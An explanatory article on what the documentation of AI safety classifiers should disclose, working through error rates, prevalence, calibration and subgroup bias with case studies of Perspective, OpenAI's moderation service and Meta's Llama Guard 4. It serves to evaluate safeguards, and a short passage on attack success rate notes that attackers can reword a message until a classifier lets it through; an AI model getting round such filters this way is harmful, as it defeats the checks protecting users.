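# What the documentation of a safety classifier should disclose before others rely on it

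## What a safety classifier is and what its error rates mean

A safety classifier is a model that labels content as harmful or acceptable under a policy. The content may be a question to a chatbot, the chatbot's answer, a photograph or a social media post. Vendors also sell these models as guard models, guardrails and moderation models. The classifier returns a label, often with the rule that the content breaks and a score between 0 and 1. It does not answer users or carry out their requests, and another part of the product acts on the result.

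Many organisations that run a safety classifier did not build it. These adopters know its errors mainly from what the developer publishes, usually in a model card, which is a document that states a model's intended use, test results and limits. Adopters can use that document to predict how the classifier will behave on their own traffic only if the developer has reported the right error rates and explained how they came about.

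### Where the classifier sits and what a flag sets off

A safety classifier that checks user input can stop an attempted jailbreak (a prompt written to get round a model's safety training) before the main model runs. One that checks model output can catch a harmful result of an innocent request, as when an image generator turns a harmless prompt into an indecent picture. *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison by the testing firm Artificial Analysis in partnership with the chipmaker NVIDIA, covers both uses and notes that a product checking output may have to hold an answer back until the classifier has finished. OpenAI's guide to its free moderation service for developers, which scores text and images, describes the same problem. If an application streams an answer word by word, the scores arrive only after the whole answer is complete, when the user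 may already have read most of it.

Platforms that accept photographs, videos or files also run classifiers on uploads. For child sexual abuse material (CSAM), OpenAI's developer guide *Build with child safety in mind* recommends hash matching, which compares a digital fingerprint of the upload with those of known abuse images. Hash matching cannot recognise uncatalogued images, so the guide also recommends classifiers for new material.

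A flag can lead to a block, a human review, a restriction on the user's account or a report to an authority. For CSAM in the United States, the report goes to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the nonprofit that runs the national reporting hub. A flag can also send content to another model. OpenAI says in *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* that in areas such as biology and self-harm, it uses small, fast classifiers to pick out relevant content and then a slower reasoning model to examine it.

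These consequences determine how much harm an error does. A wrong flag that sends a message to a reviewer wastes perhaps a minute of the reviewer's time, but one that closes an account or starts a police inquiry does far more harm. OpenAI advises developers to treat its moderation scores as signals for their own policy, not as automatic decisions to block. One reason is that a chatbot's refusal can trigger a flag, since refusals often mention the harmful thing the chatbot is declining to help with.

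### Who relies on a classifier without having built it

Adopters range from very large companies to very small ones. OpenAI develops classifiers, but it also runs one from the child-safety organisation Thorn on content that users upload, according to its *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse*. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) concerns start-ups with no safety team. ROOST makes open-source safety tools, including a review console called Coop, through which OpenAI offers its own CSAM classifier free to approved organisations. Applicants must have a way to review flagged content and report it to NCMEC. Governments and charities also use CSAM classifiers, and not only for filtering. *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) mentions analysing reported material,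 ranking cases by urgency and identifying victims.

Teams that rely on a safety classifier have to choose a threshold, the score above which an item is flagged. They also have to decide how many reviewers to employ and what other safeguards to add, given what the classifier tends to miss. François, Mitchell and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI 'Model Cards' Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety*, argue that teams without error data set thresholds wrongly, put reviewers in the wrong places and sometimes abandon the tool. A team that knows its classifier does badly on a certain kind of image can send those images to human reviewers instead. François and colleagues argue from experience in the field, and several of them have built or run such systems, but they do not measure how often these problems occur.

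### One table of counts

Suppose a developer tests a classifier on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 acceptable items. The classifier flags 900 of the harmful items and 50 of the acceptable ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Acceptable | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |
| Total | 950 | 1,050 | 2,000 |

The usual measures all come out of this table.

- **Recall** is the share of harmful items that the classifier flags: 900 / 1,000, or 90%. Some developers report the false negative rate, which is the remaining 10%.
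- **False positive rate** is the share of acceptable items that the classifier wrongly flags: 50 / 1,000, or 5%. Artificial Analysis reports the complement, 95%, under the name specificity.
- **Precision** is the share of flagged items that are in fact harmful: 900 / 950, or about 95%.
- **F1** is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which here is about 0.92. It runs from 0 to 1, and a low value of either ingredient pulls it down sharply.
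- **Prevalence** is the share of all items that are harmful: 1,000 / 2,000, or 50%.

The rows of the table depend on the reference labels, and the columns depend on the threshold. Reference labels are the judgements that the tester treats as correct when scoring the classifier. People usually supply them, though another model can.

Recall and the false positive rate describe harm to different people. *TRACE* (2026), a test set for guard models, explains that a classifier with a high false positive rate blocks a lot of safe content and annoys users, while one with a high false negative rate lets unsafe content reach them. *TWGuard* (2026), a case study of a guard model adapted to a local linguistic context, uses the false positive rate to measure usefulness because its developers had seen false positives worsen the user experience and raise maintenance costs in deployment.

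Neither the false positive rate nor recall means much without the other, because a classifier that never flags anything has a false positive rate of zero, and one that flags everything has a recall of 100%. A developer or adopter who raises the threshold gets fewer false flags but more misses, as Google explains in its guidance for developers.

Some guard models write only the word "safe" or "unsafe", with no score to put a threshold on. *TWGuard* estimates a score from the probability that the model assigned to the first word of its answer, so the threshold can be set at any level. An adopter can do the same only if it has access to those probabilities.

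### The same classifier on real traffic

Few services receive traffic that is half harmful. Suppose the classifier from the table, with the same threshold, runs on 100,000 messages, of which 1% are harmful. It flags 900 of the 1,000 harmful messages (90%) and 4,950 of the 99,000 acceptable ones (5%), so only 900 of its 5,850 flags are correct. Precision falls from about 95% to about 15%, and F1 from about 0.92 to about 0.26, although the classifier has not changed.

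The general formula, for prevalence p, recall r and false positive rate f, is:

precision = (p × r) / (p × r + (1 − p) × f)

When p is small, the term (1 − p) × f is much larger than the rest unless f is also small. With recall fixed at 90% and the false positive rate at 5%, 100,000 items give the following results.

| Prevalence | Harmful items flagged | Acceptable items flagged | Precision | F1 |
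|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45,000 | 2,500 | 95% | 0.92 |
| 7% | 6,300 | 4,650 | 58% | 0.70 |
| 1% | 900 | 4,950 | 15% | 0.26 |
| 0.1% | 90 | 4,995 | 2% | 0.03 |

An adopter who planned its review team around the 95% precision in the top row would be badly wrong at a prevalence of 1%. If a reviewer needs one minute per flag, the 5,850 flags take about 98 hours, including about 82 hours on acceptable messages. Raising precision to even 50% at this prevalence and recall would require reducing the false positive rate from 5% to about 0.9%.

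OpenAI estimated that its new CSAM classifier would flag 48% fewer user uploads than its existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive images, and that a flagged image was about twice as likely to contain abuse, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). These are nearly the same finding, because if the number of correct flags stays the same and total flags fall to 52% of their previous number, precision must rise by a factor of 1 / 0.52, or about 1.9. That is a large improvement for a review team, but the ratio doesn't show whether precision rose from 5% to 10% or from 45% to 90%.

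F1 can even put two settings of one classifier in the wrong order. Suppose the adopter raises the threshold, so that the classifier flags 700 of the 1,000 harmful test items and only 5 of the 1,000 acceptable ones. On the balanced test set F1 drops from 0.92 to 0.82, and the new threshold looks worse. On traffic with 1% harmful messages the classifier now makes 700 correct flags and 495 wrong ones, and F1 rises from 0.26 to about 0.64. Someone who picked the threshold by its F1 on the balanced test would have picked the one with the much lower F1 in service. (Whether it is the wrong choice overall depends on how bad a miss is. For child abuse images an adopter might well accept thousands of false flags to find the extra 200.)

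Published comparisons combine results from test sets with different prevalences. Artificial Analysis ranked classifiers by their average F1 on three equally weighted test sets. In ToxicChat, a collection of real prompts to a public chatbot, about 7% of the prompts are toxic. In XSTest, a set of hand-written prompts, 44% (200 of 450) are unsafe. A classifier with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 5% on both would have an F1 of about 0.70 on the ToxicChat mix and 0.92 on the XSTest mix, and the average of the two would not show how it performs on any actual service. Artificial Analysis also reports recall and specificity separately, because F1 does not show where the errors come from, and an adopter can use those figures instead.

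An F1 score reported without its prevalence and threshold therefore cannot be applied to another setting. Recall and the false positive rate transfer better because neither depends on the ratio of harmful to acceptable items, and an adopter who knows its own prevalence can put them into the formula above. Both still depend on how hard the items are to classify. The 250 safe prompts in XSTest, for example, contain words that often occur in unsafe requests, so they are useful for detecting an oversensitive classifier but do not represent ordinary conversation. A false positive rate measured on XSTest will probably overstate the rate on everyday messages, and one measured on very bland text will understate it.

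Some developers avoid choosing a threshold by reporting the area under the precision-recall curve. The tester calculates precision and recall at every possible threshold, plots one against the other and measures the area under the line. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), which documents the model behind its moderation service, reports this area for each harm category, for text only. The figures range from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content. Because precision depends on prevalence, the area does too. A classifier that assigned scores at random would get an area roughly equal to the prevalence, so 0.637 is impressive if 1% of the test items were harmful and mediocre if half of them were. OpenAI does not state the prevalence behind each figure, the threshold for flagging or the false positive rate, so an adopter cannot work out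 from this document how many flags to expect.

In *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer asked how to choose a threshold, and whether a score of 50% for sexual content meant pornography or a woman in a short skirt. Someone suggested in reply that OpenAI return its own flagging threshold with each result, so that developers would not have to guess it.

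Low prevalence also magnifies mistakes in the reference labels. Suppose the people labelling the same 100,000 messages recognise every harmful one but wrongly mark 1% of the acceptable ones as harmful. This adds 990 mislabelled messages to the 1,000 that are harmful. If the classifier flags 5% of the mislabelled messages, as it does other acceptable messages, its measured recall falls from 90% to about 48%, and about nine in ten of its apparent misses are labelling errors. Labels can also follow a different policy from the classifier's. Artificial Analysis tested ShieldGemma, a Google classifier that takes its policy as an instruction, with a guideline broader than the four categories Google advertises for it, so the score partly reflects performance outside those categories. An adopter needs to know who made the labels and what rules they followed.

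### What ordinary accuracy figures leave out

Even a complete table of counts, with its prevalence and threshold, leaves four things unreported.

The attack success rate is the share of deliberate attempts to get harmful content past the classifier that succeed. Recall on ordinary harmful messages is a poor predictor of this rate, because an attacker can reword a message until some version passes. If a classifier has a recall of 90%, even an unskilled attacker making ten independent attempts would get at least one message through about 65% of the time.

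**Calibration.** A classifier is well calibrated if its scores match how often items are harmful, so that about 80 of every 100 items scored 0.8 are harmful. OpenAI announced in *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* that it had calibrated its scores to reflect this likelihood, but it also tells developers that policies built on the scores may need recalibration as it upgrades the model. A change in the share of harmful items can also make scores inaccurate. Scores calibrated on a test set that is half harmful will be too high on traffic that is almost all acceptable.

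A **subgroup error** is an error rate for one group of inputs, such as text in one language or dialect, or pictures of people of one race. Rodriguez and colleagues report that, in tests of OpenAI's CSAM classifier, the main signal flagged about 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black children, against 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. A single recall figure for all images would have hidden that difference.

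A harm taxonomy is the list of harm categories that a classifier is meant to recognise. Coverage can fail because the list omits a category or because the classifier performs badly on one. OpenAI's moderation model has 13 categories, seven of which work only on text. For an image without text, OpenAI returns a score of 0 in those seven, the same score a harmless item might get. Error rates can also vary widely between categories. In the law-related tests of *Poly-Guard* (2025), a collection of test items based on written safety policies, the false positive rate of Meta's Llama Guard 3 8B ranged from 32% in one risk category to 100% in others.

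### Model cards and system cards

One place an adopter can look for these figures is the model card. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed this short document, which describes a model's intended uses, how its developers evaluated it, and its test results across different conditions and groups of people. Hugging Face, the largest public host of open models, publishes an *Annotated Model Card Template* with sections for intended use, out-of-scope use, test data, metrics and limitations. Developers are supposed to break results down by factors such as task and population subgroup, but according to the template, most use the section for aggregate scores.

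A system card describes a whole AI product, including the safeguards around the model. Alsallakh, Cheema and colleagues proposed it in *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning* as an overview of a system's components and how they interact. The distinction between model and product matters because one model can serve several products. Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) gives the example of an image classifier that could be used in a system that flags harmful posts or in one that recommends posts people might like. A model card for that classifier would cover what it recognises in a picture but not what happens to the picture afterwards. By contrast, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) covers both an image generator and the safeguards around it.

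An adopter should not read a system card as a model card for one of the filters inside the system. Suppose a product has two filters that each miss 10% of harmful items, and their misses are independent. Together, the filters miss 1%. A company that licenses one filter because of the product's 1% miss rate will see ten times as many misses as it expected, even if its traffic and threshold are the same as the product's.

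*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) reviews earlier studies of model documentation in general, which cover safety classifiers only by implication. Those studies found that developers write mostly about a model's details, training data and intended use, and cover its limitations and evaluation much less well. One study of model reuse also found a significant gap between the performance that providers claimed and the performance that independent users measured. Exaggeration may explain some of that gap, but for a safety classifier, a change in the prevalence of harmful content would be enough to produce one even if the developer had reported every number correctly.

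## The toxicity classifier in the first model cards paper

Mitchell and colleagues illustrated their proposal for model cards with two example cards, one for a model that detects smiles in photographs and one for a safety classifier, the toxicity model of Perspective. Perspective is a free service that scores online comments, launched in 2017 by Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that the service processed 500 million requests a day at its peak, and that the New York Times and Vox Media built it into their comment systems.

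### What the paper asked developers to report

The proposed card has nine sections: model details, intended use, factors, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. "Factors" are the groups of people and the technical conditions across which performance might vary. The developer gives results for each factor and for combinations of them under "quantitative analyses", since a model can perform well for women overall and for Black people overall but poorly for Black women.

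For a classifier that outputs labels, Mitchell and colleagues recommend reporting four error rates: the false positive rate, the false negative rate, the false discovery rate (the share of flagged items that are acceptable, or 100% minus precision), and the false omission rate (the share of unflagged items that are harmful). They also ask for the threshold, the reason for choosing it, and confidence intervals, which matter most for groups with few test items. An adopter could combine those figures with the prevalence of harmful items in its own data to estimate its reviewers' workload.

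Mitchell and colleagues wrote that a model card's accuracy depends on the integrity of whoever writes it, and they recommended outside audits as well. Google, where most of them worked, now describes a looser format in *Explore a model card*, with four broad parts: summary, usage and limitations, implementation, and evaluation. The outline does not include results by group.

### The Perspective card

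Jigsaw trained the toxicity model to predict how likely people are to perceive a comment as toxic, meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough that it would probably make someone leave the discussion. The card lists three intended uses: supporting human moderators, giving commenters feedback, and letting readers control what they see. It rules out fully automated moderation and judgements about specific individuals. Crowdworkers labelled the training data, which came from forums such as Wikipedia and the New York Times. The card gives few other details about the data because they are proprietary.

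The test set consists of artificial sentences made by inserting identity terms such as "gay" or "black" into templates. Slides from a Jigsaw talk published by Data Council give two of the templates: "I am" followed by an identity term, which counts as non-toxic, and "I hate" followed by the same term, which counts as toxic. The original set uses 50 terms and has 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic. The card uses a version that also combines terms.

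In real comments, toxic remarks mention some groups far more often than others, so a classifier can learn to treat a group's name as a sign of toxicity. Artificial sentences can be identical except for the name, so any difference in scores must come from the name. They are less realistic, however, and according to the card's caveats, the templates cover only a small set of very specific comments.

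The card gives one measure for each identity term, the pinned AUC. AUC (the area under the curve of recall against false positive rate) is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen non-toxic one. A perfect classifier has an AUC of 1.0 and a random one 0.5. For the pinned AUC, the tester calculates the AUC on a mixture of comments, half about the group the term names and half sampled at random from the whole test set.

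The mixture matters because a classifier can rank sentences correctly within a group and still treat the group unfairly. Suppose it gives "I am gay" a score of 0.6, "I hate gay people" 0.9, and an insult aimed at another group 0.5. The two sentences about gay people are in the right order, but any threshold low enough to catch the insult also flags "I am gay". The pinned AUC is lower as a result.

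Jigsaw researchers Borkan, Dixon and colleagues soon showed, in *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias* (2019), that the measure can overstate or understate bias when the share of toxic examples differs between groups. The templates' design avoids this problem, but an adopter who repeated the measurement on its own comments would encounter it.

A bigger problem for adopters is that nobody can calculate the number of wrong flags from a pinned AUC. The toxicity card gives no threshold, recall or false positive rate. The paper's other example, a card for a smile detector meant for "fun" photo applications, has more usable figures because it reports all four error rates, with 95% confidence intervals, at a stated threshold of 0.5.

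### What the repair fixed and what it left

The card shows the toxicity model's results for versions 1 and 5. Version 1 did badly on several terms, especially "lesbian", "gay" and "homosexual", while version 5 performed much more evenly across terms. Between the two versions, Jigsaw had added non-toxic training comments containing terms that had mostly appeared in toxic comments. Mitchell and colleagues concluded that developers should update the card with every release.

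The card presents its group results as charts. Numbers come from Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, who compared version 1 with version 6 using three separate AUCs for each group:

- The subgroup AUC compares toxic and non-toxic comments about the group, so it shows whether the classifier can tell them apart at all.
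- The second AUC compares non-toxic comments about the group with toxic comments from the rest of the data. A low value means that the group will suffer false positives.
- The third compares toxic comments about the group with non-toxic comments from the rest, and a low value means missed abuse.

On the artificial sentences, version 1 had a subgroup AUC of at least 0.98 for every term in the table below, so it could tell toxic sentences from harmless ones within each group. It failed on the second measure, which the last two columns convert into the chance that a harmless sentence about the group scores higher than a toxic sentence from the rest of the data (ignoring ties).

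| Identity term | AUC, version 1 | AUC, version 6 | Wrong order, version 1 | Wrong order, version 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| homosexual | 0.43 | 0.91 | 57% | 9% |
| gay | 0.57 | 0.84 | 43% | 16% |
| lesbian | 0.67 | 0.98 | 33% | 2% |
| transgender | 0.93 | 0.99 | 7% | 1% |

That is a large improvement, but someone using the classifier on a forum for gay men could see from the second row that some of the problem remained.

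Borkan and colleagues then repeated the test on real comments. They collected 1.8 million from online forums and had crowdworkers label 450,000 of them for the identities mentioned. The real comments revealed more bias than the templates had. Version 6 improved on short comments about most groups, but not on those about Black or Asian people, groups for which no extra non-toxic training data had been added. When the researchers included longer comments, the two versions differed much less. The artificial sentences alone would have made the repair look more complete than it was.

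### African American English

These tests all concern whom a comment is about. A classifier can also misjudge who is speaking, a problem that became a public issue with *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019). The researchers studied two widely used collections of tweets, one of about 25,000 and one of about 100,000, that crowdworkers had labelled for offensive or abusive language. They used a statistical model to estimate from each tweet's vocabulary whether it was in African American English, a dialect common among Black Americans, or in what they called white-aligned English.

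They trained a classifier on each collection and compared false positives. Of the tweets that crowdworkers had not labelled offensive, the first classifier gave that label to 46.3% of those in African American English and 9.0% of the white-aligned ones. The second classifier's rates for the label "abusive" were 26.0% and 4.5%. Overall accuracy did not reveal this disparity, since the first classifier was more accurate on African American English (94.3%) than on white-aligned English (87.5%). More than three quarters of the tweets in that collection carried the offensive label, so a classifier could flag far too many tweets and still be right most of the time.

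The labels were partly at fault. Sap and colleagues asked crowdworkers to judge 1,351 tweets, either with no background information or with a note on the tweet's likely dialect or its author's likely race. Without a note, crowdworkers judged that African American English tweets could offend someone 42.5% of the time. This fell to 33.1% with the dialect note and 30.1% with the race note. If the original labellers made the same mistake, some of the classifiers' apparently correct flags were also wrong, and the actual false positive rates were even higher than the measured ones.

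The researchers measured these rates on classifiers they had built, not on Perspective. For Perspective they measured only correlations, and found that its toxicity scores rose with the likelihood that a tweet was in African American English. The correlation was moderate in the two labelled collections (0.31 and 0.45) and very weak in a random sample of tweets (0.06). In one of their examples, Perspective scored "I saw him yesterday" at 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday", which means the same in the dialect, at 95%. In the same year, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber found racial bias in classifiers trained on five sets of Twitter data (*Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, 2019).

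The Perspective card could not have revealed problems with dialect, because its test set varies only the group that each sentence names and keeps the rest of the wording the same. Even a card written in good faith that reports results by group can omit the group that matters to a given adopter.

### What later audits of moderation services found

Those classifiers are long obsolete, but uneven errors persist in newer ones. For *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues sent more than five million queries to five commercial moderation services, including Perspective and OpenAI's moderation service, between March and August 2024. Their test sets were half hateful and half acceptable, both overall and within each group.

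| Test set | Perspective: false positive rate | Perspective: hate missed | OpenAI: false positive rate | OpenAI: hate missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments (long, explicit) | 3.3% | 20.9% | 17.1% | 25.6% |
| HateXplain (short, explicit) | 42.3% | 20.6% | 41.1% | 8.9% |
| SBIC (stereotypes and implied hate) | 21.8% | 55% | 9% | 53.4% |

Perspective's false positive rate is more than ten times as high in the second row as in the first. Perspective may have done well on Civil Comments partly because Jigsaw, which also developed Perspective, released that collection and had it labelled under Perspective's own guidelines.

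The audit found that all five services relied on identity words. When the researchers replaced a majority-group term with "gay" in otherwise identical sentences, scores rose by 0.24 on average. OpenAI's service showed the least bias in this test. The worst single result came from another Google service, the Natural Language API. Given 200 hateful and 200 acceptable statements about Jewish people, it flagged 385, including at least 185 acceptable ones. Dialect also still caused errors. In a hand-checked sample, the researchers attributed about 7% of OpenAI's false positives and 5% of Perspective's to it. OpenAI replaced its model in September 2024, after the tests, so its results here are for the previous model.

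More recent evidence concerns reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves without hostility. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026), an audit from November, found that models' agreement with human judgement on such language was close to chance and often below it, and that the errors disproportionately affected Black users. Models built for moderation were not reliably better than general-purpose ones. Among the moderation models, Google's ShieldGemma had the best F1 and WildGuard the worst. Some of the models tested, such as GPT-4o and Gemma 2, were already old, so the newest ones may do better. But results varied enough between systems that an adopter can't assume two guard models will treat a group the same way.

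### OpenAI's developer document

OpenAI's document for its current moderation model, dated June 2026, has a short passage on fairness. OpenAI acknowledges there that its models may suffer from "counterfactual bias", meaning that a score changes when only the group named in the text changes. To reduce this bias, staff wrote templates that tended to produce hateful predictions, such as "[subject] is selfish", and filled the blank with either a real group, which made a hateful example, or an object such as "black blanket", which made a safe one. Adding 69,000 of these examples raised the average AUPRC on hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551.

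AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve, so higher is better, and the increase is substantial. The score pools hateful content about every group, so it does not measure bias. OpenAI attributes the result to "an earlier version of the model", and the document does not give the current model's figure on the same test.

The document contains no error rates by group. It breaks results down by harm category only, and those results date from September 2024. For languages, OpenAI reports that accuracy improved across forty of them compared with the previous model, without giving a rate for any. (It has published recall by race for its CSAM image classifier, so the company is not opposed to such figures in principle.)

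The template also leaves unclear what the repair taught the model. In the one example OpenAI gives, every sentence naming a real group is hateful. The template should help the model recognise insults and ignore the word "black" before "blanket", but it is less clear that it would help with "I am gay", the sort of harmless sentence that Perspective's first version got wrong.

Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 20% of acceptable posts in one dialect and 10% of all others. After a repair, the rates are 12% and 3%. The developer can truthfully report an improvement, but acceptable posts in the dialect are now flagged at four times the rate of others, up from twice. If a tenth of the acceptable test posts are in the dialect, the overall false positive rate is 3.9%. A forum whose members all write in the dialect, relying on that overall rate, would plan for 3,900 wrong flags per 100,000 acceptable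 posts and get 12,000.

An adopter therefore gets more use from a measurement of the remaining gap than from a description of a repair. If the forum knows the 12% figure, it can raise its threshold, hire reviewers or choose another classifier. From a description of the repair, it can learn that a problem existed and get an idea of what to test, but it still has to measure the gap itself. The comparison of Perspective's versions 1 and 6 showed adopters both what Jigsaw had changed and which groups were still worse off.

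### The end of Perspective

According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Perspective will run only until December 31, 2026, and Jigsaw will not help users migrate. Perspective stopped taking new usage requests in February.

Jigsaw also published model cards and threshold advice on Perspective's developer site. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) lists the cards as an example of the form. In their 2026 review, Hartmann and colleagues called this level of openness uncommon for a commercial service but found serious omissions. Jigsaw did not document who had labelled the training data, so outsiders can measure the bias against African American English but cannot trace its cause. It also did not document that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text.

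Jigsaw also did not follow the principle that each release should have a new card. It retrained the model without publishing a changelog or letting users stay on an old version. When researchers rescored a well-known set of prompts with a later version, the number labelled toxic fell by 49%. An adopter with a fixed threshold would have seen its flags change for no visible reason.

Hartmann and colleagues have asked Jigsaw to release the model versions and labelling guidelines before the shutdown, and have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts. They also warn that the volume of criticism doesn't prove Perspective was worse than its rivals. Its faults are well known because Jigsaw published enough for others to find them, which gives developers a reason to disclose less in their own model cards. Adopters who move to OpenAI's free service may face one of the same problems again,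 because OpenAI can change the model behind the name it offers, "omni-moderation-latest".

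## Meta's Llama Guard 4 card

Llama Guard 4 is a safety classifier that Meta released on April 29, 2025, for anyone to download. It reads text and images, and its 12 billion parameters fit on a single graphics processor. Meta made it by removing parts of Llama 4 Scout, a general-purpose model, and training what remained to label conversations. Adopters run their own copy, so Meta can't change the model while they are using it, the way Jigsaw changed Perspective.

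### What the classifier labels

Llama Guard 4 checks a user's prompt or a chatbot's response. It writes "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, the codes of the categories that the text falls under. Thirteen of the categories come from MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks: violent crimes, non-violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, defamation, specialized advice, privacy, intellectual property, indiscriminate weapons, hate, suicide and self-harm, sexual content, and elections. Meta added a fourteenth, code interpreter abuse, for attempts to misuse a tool that runs code for the chatbot.

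The card defines each category in a sentence, which is enough to reveal some mismatches with an adopter's own policy. "Specialized advice", for instance, includes any response containing specialized medical, legal or financial advice. A health information service could get thousands of flags that are correct under Meta's policy but useless to the service. Adopters can rewrite the category descriptions, as Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* explains, but the card's error rates would then describe a policy they no longer use. The card defines sexual content as erotica, while the sample instructions in the documentation also cover depictions of nude adults. Meta does not state which wording it used in its tests.

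### The results table

The card has one table of results, preserved with its row labels in a copy on Hugging Face, project-free-llama's *Llama Guard 4 12B*.

| Test | Recall | False positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English text | 69% | 11% | 61% |
| Multilingual text | 43% | 3% | 51% |
| Single image | 41% | 9% | 38% |
| Several images | 61% | 9% | 52% |

Meta deserves some credit for publishing a recall of 41% for its own product in this table, and for reporting recall and the false positive rate alongside F1. It also reported results for other languages separately from English. A company with Spanish-speaking customers can therefore see that the classifier missed more than half of the harmful responses in the multilingual test, which a pooled figure would have obscured.

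All the figures are for output filtering, where the classifier judges the chatbot's response, so a refusal to explain bomb-making should count as acceptable even though the question was not. The card gives no error rate for input filtering, where the classifier screens the user's prompts. Meta writes that for input filtering, Llama Guard 4 roughly matches or exceeds its predecessors overall, and that in some internal tests filtering inputs reduced safety violations more than filtering outputs did, but also led to more refusals.

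The test set is in-house. NVIDIA's *meta / llama-guard-4-12b*, which reproduces the card for NVIDIA's customers, adds a form that gives "Undisclosed" for how the test data were collected, how they were labelled and what they contain. Meta's card does not give the number of test items, the share that are harmful or the threshold.

A reader can still roughly estimate the prevalence, because recall, the false positive rate and F1 determine it when all three come from one table of counts. This gives about 16% for the English row and about 11% for the other three rows. However, Meta averaged its figures for English and for images over the thirteen MLCommons categories with equal weight, and its figures for multilingual text over seven languages (French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish and Thai). Such averages may not be consistent with any single table of counts, so the estimates could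 be well off.

The card's sample code takes the model's most likely answer rather than setting a threshold, and the testers may have done the same. Meta's *Llama-Guard-3-8B*, the card for an earlier text-only version, did explain how to put a threshold on the probability of the first word, as *TWGuard* does. Adopters of Llama Guard 4 can probably set a threshold this way too, but they would have to measure the error rates at each threshold themselves.

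### The English figures on real traffic

Suppose a chatbot gives 100,000 responses in English, of which 1% are harmful. At the card's rates, Llama Guard 4 would flag 690 of the 1,000 harmful responses and 10,890 of the 99,000 acceptable ones, so only about 6% of the flagged responses would be harmful. If the product blocked every flagged response, it would withhold about one in nine acceptable responses.

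This calculation is only indicative, because both rates are averages over categories, with defamation counting as much as violent crime whatever the mix on a real service. The false positive rate is the more doubtful of the two. The card describes the values as averages over "samples from safety categories", which suggests that the acceptable items also came from conversations about subjects such as weapons and self-harm. Those are harder to judge than ordinary requests. If the false positive rate on ordinary conversation were 1% instead of 11%, precision would be about 41%. An adopter can't tell from the card which false positive rate is closer to what it would see.

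### One model, two test sets

For each figure, the card also gives the change from Llama Guard 3, the previous generation, on the same test set. Meta compared the text results with those of the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 and the image results with those of Llama Guard 3 Vision.

| Test | Change in recall | Change in false positive rate | Change in F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English text | +4 | −3 | +8 |
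| Multilingual text | −2 | −1 | 0 |
| Single image | +10 | 0 | +8 |
| Several images | +20 | −1 | +17 |

If these figures are percentage points, Llama Guard 4 does better than the older model on English and on images, and about the same on other languages. Part of the gain on prompts with several images comes from the test set-up, because the older model accepts only one image and Meta gave it the last one.

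The comparison with Llama Guard 3 is the most useful part of the card for a team already running that model. Both models were tested on the same items, so the comparison is fair even if the items are unusual. On the 100,000 English responses above, upgrading would cut flags from about 14,500 to 11,600 and catch 40 more harmful responses.

Subtracting the changes from the new figures also gives the older models' results on the new test set. These results are far worse than those in the models' own cards, *Llama-Guard-3-8B* and Meta's *Llama-Guard-3-11B-Vision*.

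| Model and test set | Recall | False positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B, English, in its own card | 93% | 4% | 0.94 |
| The same model, from the Llama Guard 4 card | 65% | 14% | 0.53 |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision, in its own card | 92% | 2% | 0.94 |
| The same model on single images, from the Llama Guard 4 card | 31% | 9% | 0.30 |

Llama Guard 4 scored an F1 of 0.38 on single images, and its predecessor scored 0.30 on the same items. The predecessor's own card reports 0.94, so a reader who compared the scores on the two cards would wrongly conclude that Llama Guard 4 is much worse.

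Prevalence explains little of this. The figures in the 8B model's card imply that about 43% of its English test items were harmful. Reducing that to 16%, with the same recall and false positive rate, would lower F1 only from 0.94 to about 0.87. The change in averaging probably doesn't explain much either. The Vision card gives F1 for each category, and the plain average of those thirteen scores is 0.88, compared with 0.94 overall.

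The remaining possible causes of the drop are the test items and their reference labels. Meta may have written a harder test because its models were already scoring close to the maximum on the old one, which would be a good reason to change it. Or the old test items may have resembled the training data, which tends to inflate a model's scores. The card does not mention the drop.

If 1% of responses were harmful, a company that planned around the 8B card would have expected about 4,900 flags and 69 missed harmful responses per 100,000 responses. Based on the newer test set, it would expect about 14,500 flags and 350 misses from the same model. Either set might be closer to the company's own traffic, and the company can't tell which without a description of the items. Results on public test sets also vary, but outsiders can inspect the items. Red Hat AI measured F1 scores from 0.73 to 0.96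 for Llama Guard 4 on four such sets.

Meta left out comparisons with competitors' models, saying that they follow different policies. That is a reasonable objection to ranking the models. Meta also raised it in the 8B card but still included GPT-4 as a baseline there. Without such comparisons, the newer card doesn't help adopters choose between vendors.

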